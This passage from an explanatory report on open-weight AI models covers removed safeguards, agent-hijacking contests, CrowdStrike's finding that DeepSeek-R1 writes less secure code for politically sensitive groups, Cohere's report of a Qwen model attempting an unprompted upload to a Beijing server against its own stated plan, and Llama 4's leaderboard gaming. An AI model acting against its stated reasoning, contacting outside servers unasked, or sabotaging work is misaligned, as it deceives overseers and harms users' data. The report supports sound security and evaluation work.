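Most of the altered models are less powerful than the ones that worry CAISI and Anthropic. About 41% have between three and eight billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Models from Western developers, mainly Meta's Llama, account for 57% of the altered models and copies, and models from Chinese developers, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, account for 38%.

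To see how people use altered models, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended them. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The team classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

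These numbers are rough. GPT-5 classified the Hugging Face results in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The search also left out private projects and Chinese sites such as ModelScope. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) in total, or about seven each, so many may have hardly any users.

At the end of September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, far more than 10a Labs found. 10a Labs did its count about six months earlier and excluded 30% of its search results as false positives.

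Neither count measures the harm altered models have done. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence, apart from one extremist chatbot, that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. But someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company, so such misuse would be hard to detect.

### What a finding is worth without a recall

Jailbreak findings can help companies that build products on open-weight models, since most of them want the refusals to work. If a test shows that public jailbreaks work on a model, these companies can choose another model or put a filter in front of this one. Hosting companies can do the same for all their customers at once. The findings can't protect the public from someone who is willing to alter a model.

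Hijacking results remain more useful than jailbreak results because the person running an agent has no reason to weaken its resistance to hijacking, and an outside attacker usually can't change the weights. Anyone who was planning to let R1-0528 read their email can use CAISI's finding to choose a model that is more resistant to hijacking, or can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.

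The security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but some were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. An attack that succeeds against a well-defended closed model may therefore also work on weaker open-weight models.

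Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker found that open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The worst result came from an American model, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which was compromised within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

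Findings can also improve a developer's next model if the developer acts on them. GLM-5.2's resistance to public attacks suggests that a Chinese open-weight developer can do better than DeepSeek did with R1, though it is unclear how much outside criticism contributed to that resistance.

The best time to find a weakness is before the weights are public, when the developer can still delay the release or retrain the model. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, which TechInformed reports it has since done. Four days is very little time to retrain a model, and better refusals would not have removed its ability to carry out attacks. For an open-weight release, measuring what the model can do without safeguards is more informative than measuring what it refuses.

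The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a similar approach in its draft scale for jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores jailbreaks from zero to three on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. Added capability counts most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if an attacker could do as well with existing tools or other models. The scale was open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advised against relying on it before then. If companies adopt it, the release of a capable open-weight model could lower the scores of jailbreaks for closed models, because attackers would already have an alternative.

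## Faults that appeared only in coding and agent work

Two other faults, both easy to overstate, came to light during routine technical work rather than in tests that start with a harmful request or a political question. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure software when its instructions mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a file to Beijing when its job was to write a rule for detecting malware.

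### CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* came out on 20 November 2025, ten months after R1's release. The firm tested the full 671-billion-weight model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could have affected the results.

CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It changed only the system prompt between tests, meaning the standing instructions that a company places before its users' messages. The plain version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a setting ("for a financial institution"), a geopolitical phrase ("based in Taiwan", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both.

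CrowdStrike combined 121 versions of the system prompt with 50 tasks to make 6,050 prompts. It sent each one five times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 per model. Its list of added phrases contains 11 general settings, 13 particular organisations (one of them CrowdStrike) and eight geopolitical phrases. Pairing each general setting, or none, with each geopolitical phrase, or none, gives 12 × 9 = 108 versions, and using each of the 13 organisations without a geopolitical phrase brings the total to 121. If that was the design, R1 wrote 3,000 answers for each geopolitical phrase, spread over 12 settings.

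An AI model then scored the security of every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these scores, one person rated 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. Judged against that person's ratings, the AI model was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time. Its F1 score, which false alarms and missed flaws both lower, was 0.89.

With the plain system prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. CrowdStrike considered this a good result for a model of its generation. Among the models it tested, newer ones tended to write safer code than older ones, and reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models of the same size. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

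### How large the effect was

CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, and its summary says "up to 50%". The arithmetic is:

27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points

8.2 ÷ 19 = 0.43, a relative increase of 43%

For a developer working on that control system, the difference is about one extra insecure answer in every 12. Readers who see only the "50%" might think that half of R1's code was insecure, or that the rate rose by 50 points.

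The evidence for the 27.2% figure is weaker than one might expect from the total of 30,250 prompts, because each version of the system prompt produced only 250 answers, 68 of them insecure in this case. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, 19% is about 48, and the gap is 20 answers. Treating the two groups as independent random samples gives a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in 100. But CrowdStrike had 120 altered system prompts to compare with the plain one, so chance alone could be expected to produce three or four gaps of that size, and the firm seems to have chosen one of the largest as its example.

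This rough calculation is probably too harsh, because R1 did the same 50 tasks under both conditions, which removes some of the noise. CrowdStrike also says that several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name its test or say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. It also doesn't give a single rate for all 3,000 Tibet answers, which would be much stronger evidence than the 27.2%.

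The 27.2% version added both an industrial control system and Tibet, while the 19% baseline added neither. Code for industrial equipment might be worse wherever the equipment is. To isolate the effect of Tibet, CrowdStrike would have to compare the 27.2% version with one that had an industrial control system but no location, or one that placed the system in the United States. Both appear to have been among its 121 versions, but CrowdStrike doesn't report their results.

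Random grading errors affect both groups of answers, so they tend to shrink a real difference and rarely create a false one. It would be more worrying if the grader reacted to the setting, for instance by judging code more strictly because it was meant for a power plant. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its grader saw the system prompt.

CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle PayPal payments, and R1 produced a secure program that was ready to use. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, where anyone with access to the code could read them, and handled user data unsafely. The program also wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, but R1 wrote that it followed PayPal's best practices.

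In the other example, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, with a prompt that combined several of the sensitive phrases. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form, a user database and an administration panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws in every site, and 35% of the sites stored passwords with weak protection or none. The flaws were much less severe when it asked for a football fan club's website instead. The firm gives no count for the fan club sites, so the size of the difference is unclear.

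### Code planned and then withheld

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, the spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In R1's reasoning traces for these refusals, CrowdStrike found detailed plans for the task, often with system requirements and pieces of code. In some, R1 wrote that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping might be against policy, then planned to focus on the technical side. It finished the plan, then answered with a one-sentence apology.

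CrowdStrike was running the bare model, so the refusal must have come from the weights, although the firm's name for it, an "intrinsic kill switch", suggests a separate mechanism. A simpler description is that post-training made the model very likely to apologize at the start of its answer, whatever the trace contains.

The Falun Gong refusals look different from the ones other researchers found when they asked R1 about politics, which usually came with an empty trace. Promptfoo's shortcut of counting replies without a trace would have missed the Falun Gong refusals. A test based only on the traces would also have missed them, because the traces contain the help that the user never received.

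CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it counted refusals as secure answers. If it did, its vulnerability rates for Falun Gong are too low, because an answer with no code can't contain a vulnerability. If it left refusals out, those rates are based on far fewer answers than the rates for other phrases.

### Why a place name might make code worse

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage software written for the Chinese government's opponents, and the details support this view. Most of the code for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw. Invalid PHP fails as soon as someone runs it, so it is a poor way to hide a weakness. A saboteur would also want Falun Gong to receive the code, but R1 often refused to supply any.

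CrowdStrike suggests that the effect could be an unintended result of political training, and relates it to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour far outside that task. In the experiments that gave emergent misalignment its name, researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

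CrowdStrike offers a possible explanation but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. To comply with China's rules on AI, DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to certain subjects. R1 could then have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things in general. When one of those words appears in the system prompt, the association may push R1 towards whatever bad behaviour the task allows, such as writing bad code in a coding task.

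R1 may instead write worse code whenever its instructions contain something odd or distracting. CrowdStrike says that the quality of R1's code varied greatly once the firm added phrases to the system prompt, and that this was "especially true" of politically sensitive ones, which implies that some other phrases also had an effect. One phrase it tested, "run by the Islamic State", is a useful control. If code for the Islamic State was as bad as code for Uyghurs, R1 might do worse work for any group that its training text links to conflict. CrowdStrike doesn't publish R1's rate for that phrase, or the Western models' rates with any of the sensitive phrases, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is peculiar to R1.

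The smaller model's results also fit poorly with the political explanation. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern in the 70-billion-weight Llama distilled from R1, often in a more extreme form. But that model was probably trained on very little political material during distillation, and it censored almost nothing in the R1dacted tests. It may have picked up R1's associations in some less obvious way, or a smaller model may be easier to distract. The Bau laboratory did get it to refuse political requests, so the evidence about what it inherited is mixed.

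Because the weights are public, other researchers can test which of these explanations is right. If political post-training is responsible, the effect should be weaker in R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to remove the censorship, and in DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model and censors much less. If odd context is responsible, the effect should be similar in all three models and in Western ones. CrowdStrike published its list of phrases but not the 50 tasks, so another team would have to write its own tasks.

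CrowdStrike sells security products, and its report ends with an invitation to try them. This gives it a commercial reason to find new dangers in AI coding tools. It has no obvious commercial reason to want open-weight models restricted, since it later signed Microsoft's letter supporting them. There is reasonable evidence that R1's code got somewhat worse with these phrases, but only weak evidence about why.

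The people the phrases describe are the most exposed to this fault. A Uyghur organisation, for example, would naturally mention its name and purpose in its coding assistant's system prompt. Most other users of R1 have more reason to care about the 19% that occurred without a trigger phrase.

### Qwen3.8's attempt to upload a file

A model working as an agent only produces text. A program around it detects tool calls, which are commands written in a particular format, runs them, and returns the results to the model. Downloaded weights therefore can't contact anyone by themselves, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can.

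Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights and uses about six billion at a time. It was available to download by 26 August 2026, when Willison's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* described running it on a desktop machine. On 26 October, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that the model had tried to send a diagnostic file from inside a closed test environment to a storage container in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning trace that it would use no tools.

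Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model was working on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of cybersecurity skills. Its task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a script with curl, a command-line program for transferring data, and then runs it. The model looked at the machine's temporary files, installed utilities and settings for finding internet addresses. It then issued a command to upload a short, fixed piece of test text to an Alibaba Cloud address. The upload didn't include anything the model had just learned about the machine.

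Cohere's environment had no internet connection, so the upload failed. The company warned that the same request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests, and when it gave the model the same prompt again, the model wrote the rule as asked. Cohere calculated that at this rate, agents that take 10 million actions in a week might make up to 100 of these attempts. This estimate assumes that the model behaves in everyday use as it did in the tests.

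The researchers then gave the model pieces of reasoning and half-written commands to complete. It often filled in suspicious addresses, some of them on Alibaba's servers in China. Like the test in which other researchers wrote the start of R1's trace, this shows how the model tends to continue text that someone else has started, but not how often it would begin a network command by itself.

### A planted instruction or a habit from training

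Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation" to such behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

Several outside researchers thought the most likely cause was the model's training. Developers train models to act as agents in large numbers of practice environments. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to write those addresses by default. A developer quoted by Franzen asked whether anyone would suspect a Cohere model that wrote code pointing to Cohere's infrastructure. Others compared the case to an American model that used Amazon's cloud storage.

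Some people who write detection rules suggested instead that the model was checking its work. Someone writing a rule to catch suspicious transfers might well make a harmless transfer and look at the record it leaves. But this explanation fits the details less well, because the rule was for catching a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload. It also doesn't explain why the model chose an address in Beijing.

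In follow-up tests, the model filled in its maker's addresses. Either the training explanation or a backdoor planted by Alibaba could account for this, so the tests don't settle the question. The better argument against a backdoor is that this one would have been useless, because it sent a fixed piece of text that contained no secrets, and did so too seldom to collect much.

The destination may not have existed. An X user posted a screenshot of an error from Alibaba's cloud for the storage container, and Franzen got the reply "NoSuchBucket" when he tried the address. Both checks came after Cohere had published, so they don't show whether the container existed earlier. A model that invents addresses can still be dangerous, because somebody else might later register the name and receive whatever is sent there. A developer who wanted to plant a working version could make it much harder to catch.

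After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the model's trace, the exact sequence of tokens and a script for repeating the test. The Indian Express reported that one researcher who went through the traces concluded that Qwen can make up suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. That conclusion came from reading Cohere's records, not from independently reproducing the test. For a more precise check, anyone who has the weights can feed in the published tokens up to the point where the command begins and calculate how likely the model was to write it.

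Alibaba hadn't commented when Reuters and VentureBeat, Franzen's publication, ran their stories on the day of the announcement. *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026), a developer blog post, still described the cause as unknown on 15 November.

Cohere competes with Alibaba. It sells its models to companies and governments as "sovereign AI" that they can run under their own control, and its post presents the incident as a reason to doubt that a downloaded model keeps data on the premises. It hasn't published the same test on its own models, or on Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or Kimi, so this evidence doesn't show whether Qwen is unusual. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere's Nick Frosst claimed Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere had described only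 one model doing this, and very rarely, so its evidence doesn't support a claim about Qwen models in general.

The finding became more political because, a week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Cohere asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also cover models that run on government computers. Zhang said he wasn't asking for full regulation of open-weight models, and that companies should treat them like any other software downloaded from the internet.

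That advice is sensible whether the cause is a bad habit, a hijacking or a backdoor. In each case, a company can protect its data by blocking the agent's outgoing connections, except to the addresses the agent needs. It can do this without a corrected model from Alibaba.

### Why chat tests missed both faults

Qwen's upload command became an attempt to contact a server only because a program was set up to run whatever the model wrote. In a chat window, the command would have been a line of text. A tester could not have found this fault by asking Qwen thousands of questions about China or trying every public jailbreak on it.

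R1's fault was in the text it produced, but few people would have spotted it by reading. The Uyghur website looked finished, and someone could have signed up and used it without noticing that strangers could also use the administration panel. It might also pass a coding benchmark that checks whether a program does what the user asked. CrowdStrike points out that earlier public tests of R1 mostly used jailbreaks or openly political questions. Their graders were looking for dangerous instructions or propaganda.

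Both faults also take many attempts to detect. One refusal to answer a question about Tiananmen is enough to make a tester suspicious of R1. But if R1 writes insecure code 27% of the time instead of 19%, a tester who collects 20 programs under each condition should expect five or six insecure ones against four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For Qwen, even at the full rate of one in 100,000, a tester who ran 1,000 agent actions would have about a 1% chance of seeing an upload, and would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance.

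Running a model locally lets a tester read its reasoning traces, but in both cases the traces would have misled the tester. R1's traces contained help that was missing from its answers, and Qwen's trace contained a promise to use no tools just before the model tried to use one. Anyone monitoring an agent has to record the commands it issues as well as the plans it writes.

Unlike most testers, CrowdStrike had a good guess about where to look. R1's refusals had already revealed the subjects on which its training was unusual, and the firm says political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. It thinks other models may also have trigger words, but their users would have no similar list of subjects to start from.

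## Llama 4 and the gap between announced and measured performance

Testers needed many thousands of runs to find the faults in R1's code and Qwen's network commands. A developer's performance claims are easier to check, because anyone who can run the weights can repeat the named test and compare scores. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, outsiders found a discrepancy within two days.

### The model behind Meta's score

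Meta published the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad range of tests, and added that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta's entry second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

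People who downloaded Maverick noticed that it wrote more plainly than the leaderboard model, which gave long, expressive answers full of emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The difference remained when they used Meta's recommended system prompt. On 7 April, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported the testers' complaints. The AI newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that Meta's announcement had already explained the difference by identifying the leaderboard model as a separate "experimental chat version", which Meta hadn't released.

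Meta had broken no explicit rule, since LMArena didn't forbid customised versions, and Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. But Meta put the score in an announcement that invited readers to download Maverick, and didn't say there that the download would behave differently.

In a statement on 8 April quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the company had customised the model to please human voters, and promised to update its policies. LMArena also publicly released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the published version of Maverick to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, with a reported score of 1273, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

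### What a gap of 144 points means

LMArena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players of games and sports. Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry method instead finds the set of ratings that best accounts for all the votes at once. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is:

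1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The unreleased version scored 1417 and the published one 1273, a gap of 144 points, which gives odds of 10^(144/400), or about 2.29 to 1. At those odds, voters would be expected to prefer the unreleased version about 70% of the time.

That is a large difference between two versions of one model, but the fall from second place to 32nd makes it look even larger. Many models have nearly the same rating, so a few points can move a model several places.

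Presentation accounts for some of the gap. LMArena has an optional Style Control setting that adjusts ratings for features such as answer length and formatting. When The Decoder switched it on, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth. LMArena's voters didn't especially like the published Maverick, but on tests with right and wrong answers it performed roughly as Meta had led people to expect. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its combined index, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3, which Meta had said Maverick matched on reasoning and coding.

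In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's announcement mentions a special version only for LMArena, so his claim goes further than the known facts. LeCun was in a position to know, but he didn't say which other scores he meant, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an angry departure.

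Meta's claim about Scout's memory was also misleading. The company advertised a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of 10 million tokens, but it had trained Scout on passages of no more than 256,000. Its evidence included "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to retrieve one planted fact from a long text. Interconnects considers such a test necessary but not sufficient. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, uses a harder test, with questions about who knows what at each point in a long narrative. Scout may well accept 10 million tokens, but at 120,000 tokens it answered only 15.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for Maverick and 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

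### Entering many versions and publishing one

LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names and see the scores privately, without having to publish them. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies the anonymous models belonged to. They found 27 from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

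Votes are a sample, so every rating contains some luck. A company that enters many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

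Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, and it is also Singh and colleagues' point, since a company that can choose between two noisy scores will pick the higher one. The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. The paper's simulation put it at around 100 points for ten versions in one passage and around 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in after release.

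A rough calculation supports Arena's position on luck. The scores of the identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if these are the usual 95% margins. The highest of 27 random draws is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Maverick's gap was 144 points, so luck of this kind can't explain most of it, and the 70% preference must come mainly from real differences between the two versions.

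New votes remove the luck, but a company still benefits from choosing the version that voters like most. LMArena sees nothing wrong with that, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The practice misleads people only if the company then releases a different version, as Meta did. People outside Meta and LMArena don't know how the other private versions scored, so they can't tell how much the choice helped.

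*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and competes with Meta and Google. They disclosed this and said their interest began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Arena says any company could have tested as many private versions as its capacity allowed, and that it helped Cohere test nine.

By April 2026 Arena had closed the loophole that Meta used. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the score and tests again. Companies may still test several versions privately, but a score that includes pre-release votes stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

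### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Companies with models on LMArena receive many of the prompts that visitors type, so they can see what voters tend to ask. Singh and colleagues trained a model several times on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from LMArena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, rose from 23.5% with no LMArena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the mixture. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that an AI model, not human voters, judges ArenaHard. The researchers had already argued that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's, but they didn't run the trained models on the live site, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

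Open-weight developers had less of this data to learn from. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the total and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Meta was one of the few open-weight developers that could collect prompts on a large scale.

If a model's training data includes a test's questions and answers, its score may reflect memory rather than ability. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train on much of the public internet, where many tests are available. Some critics accused Meta of deliberately training Llama 4 on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true and we would never do that". A high score on a public test can't show whether he was right. Testers get better evidence by giving the model a comparable unpublished test, which is part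 of what CAISI does.

### Faulty copies and faulty marking

Al-Dahle offered another explanation for the mixed reports about Llama 4. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and the companies hosting them needed several days to get their software working properly. Hosting errors could plausibly cause poor answers, because the software has to reproduce a model's design exactly, down to the format of the prompt. But they couldn't have caused the gap on LMArena, where Meta had entered a different model. Al-Dahle also gave no measurements of how much hosting errors had affected the answers.

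The Bau laboratory found that the rounded version of Perplexity's R1 1776 model refused political questions that the unrounded version answered. Rounding doesn't always do damage, though. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 and first checked its copy by repeating two of the developer's own tests: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Its results matched the developer's, so neither the rounding nor a mistake in its setup seems to have lowered the scores much. Without this check, a tester whose scores fall short of the developer's can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the copy is faulty.

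Testers make scoring errors too. Artificial Analysis at first rejected some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers because they were in the wrong format. When it began to accept answers such as "The best answer is A", Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, though the models had not changed. The first figure had made Scout look much weaker than it was.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three tests, and the other models in the comparison scored between 95% and 100%. A drop of even 5% would have moved GLM-5.2 from the middle of the group to the bottom. CAISI's figures for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4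 Pro match those it published in May, which suggests it didn't rerun those models with Z.ai's prompt. Using the developer's prompt is a reasonable way to measure the best a model can do, but it means small differences in these scores are weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open-weight model in the world. He had built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further, and his published scores were higher than GPT-4o's on several standard tests. Within days, Artificial Analysis and other testers ran the published weights and got much lower scores, below even those of Llama 3.1 70B.

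Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload, and he gave some testers access to a hosted version. It did better, but they couldn't inspect what was running on the server, so the result was inconclusive. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, then admitted that he couldn't reproduce the original scores. About a month after the announcement, he blamed part of the difference on a bug in his evaluation code.

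Reflection 70B's announced scores didn't match any model that outsiders could examine. Meta's score of 1417 was real, but it came from a model that people couldn't download. In both cases, testers could establish the facts because weights were public. If Shumer had offered only the hosted version of Reflection, its users would have gotten good answers with no way to know which model wrote them.

### CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

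Most disputes about more recent models concern scores that are accurate but come from tests that favour the model. CAISI has measured several Chinese models on its own selection of tests, and has also studied their safeguards and politics.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came close to the best American models on some tests and fell well short on others. NIST reports that it scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, the best of the seven models compared, and 83.8% on GPQA, against 86.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported problems in real software, it scored 56.2%, against 63% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4. The choice of tests therefore strongly affects how good such a model looks.

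CAISI found the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it could compare its results with the developer's. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. By CAISI's, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, so the disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on science questions and beat it on three sets of mathematics problems, but did worse on the two tests that CAISI described as held out, meaning developers shouldn't have seen the questions. V4 Pro scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 60% on PortBench, CAISI's own programming test.

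Many strong models now score above 90% on GPQA and nearly 100% on school-level mathematics contests. These tests no longer distinguish the best models from those slightly behind, so a developer who relies on them will make its model look closer to the best than it is, even if every score it reports is accurate.

To combine its tests, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The scores are on the same kind of scale as LMArena's, but they reflect the odds of solving a task instead of winning a vote. V4 Pro scored 800 points and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to succeed about 76% of the time.

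The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's choices. It gave equal weight to five fields, and abstract reasoning has only one listed test, ARC-AGI-2, so that test counts as much as all the mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did badly on it. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, which rules out choosing tests because DeepSeek failed them. In DeepSeek's favour, it also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

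The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's results show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it staying about the same. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the British AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. All three sources put the best open-weight models months behind the best closed ones, but they disagree on whether the gap is closing.

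### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it described the model as the strongest open-source one on standard coding tests, with a capability roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, although its safeguards were mixed. But CAISI disagreed with the comparison to Opus, and estimated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

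In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On the private PortBench, where a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. The table adds four models for comparison. CAISI's figures for two of them, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, come from its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
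|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one. The wider gap is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 trained on SWE-bench's problems, because percentages exaggerate the change. Opus 4.8's odds of solving a problem are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Z.ai also claimed a score below Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.2.

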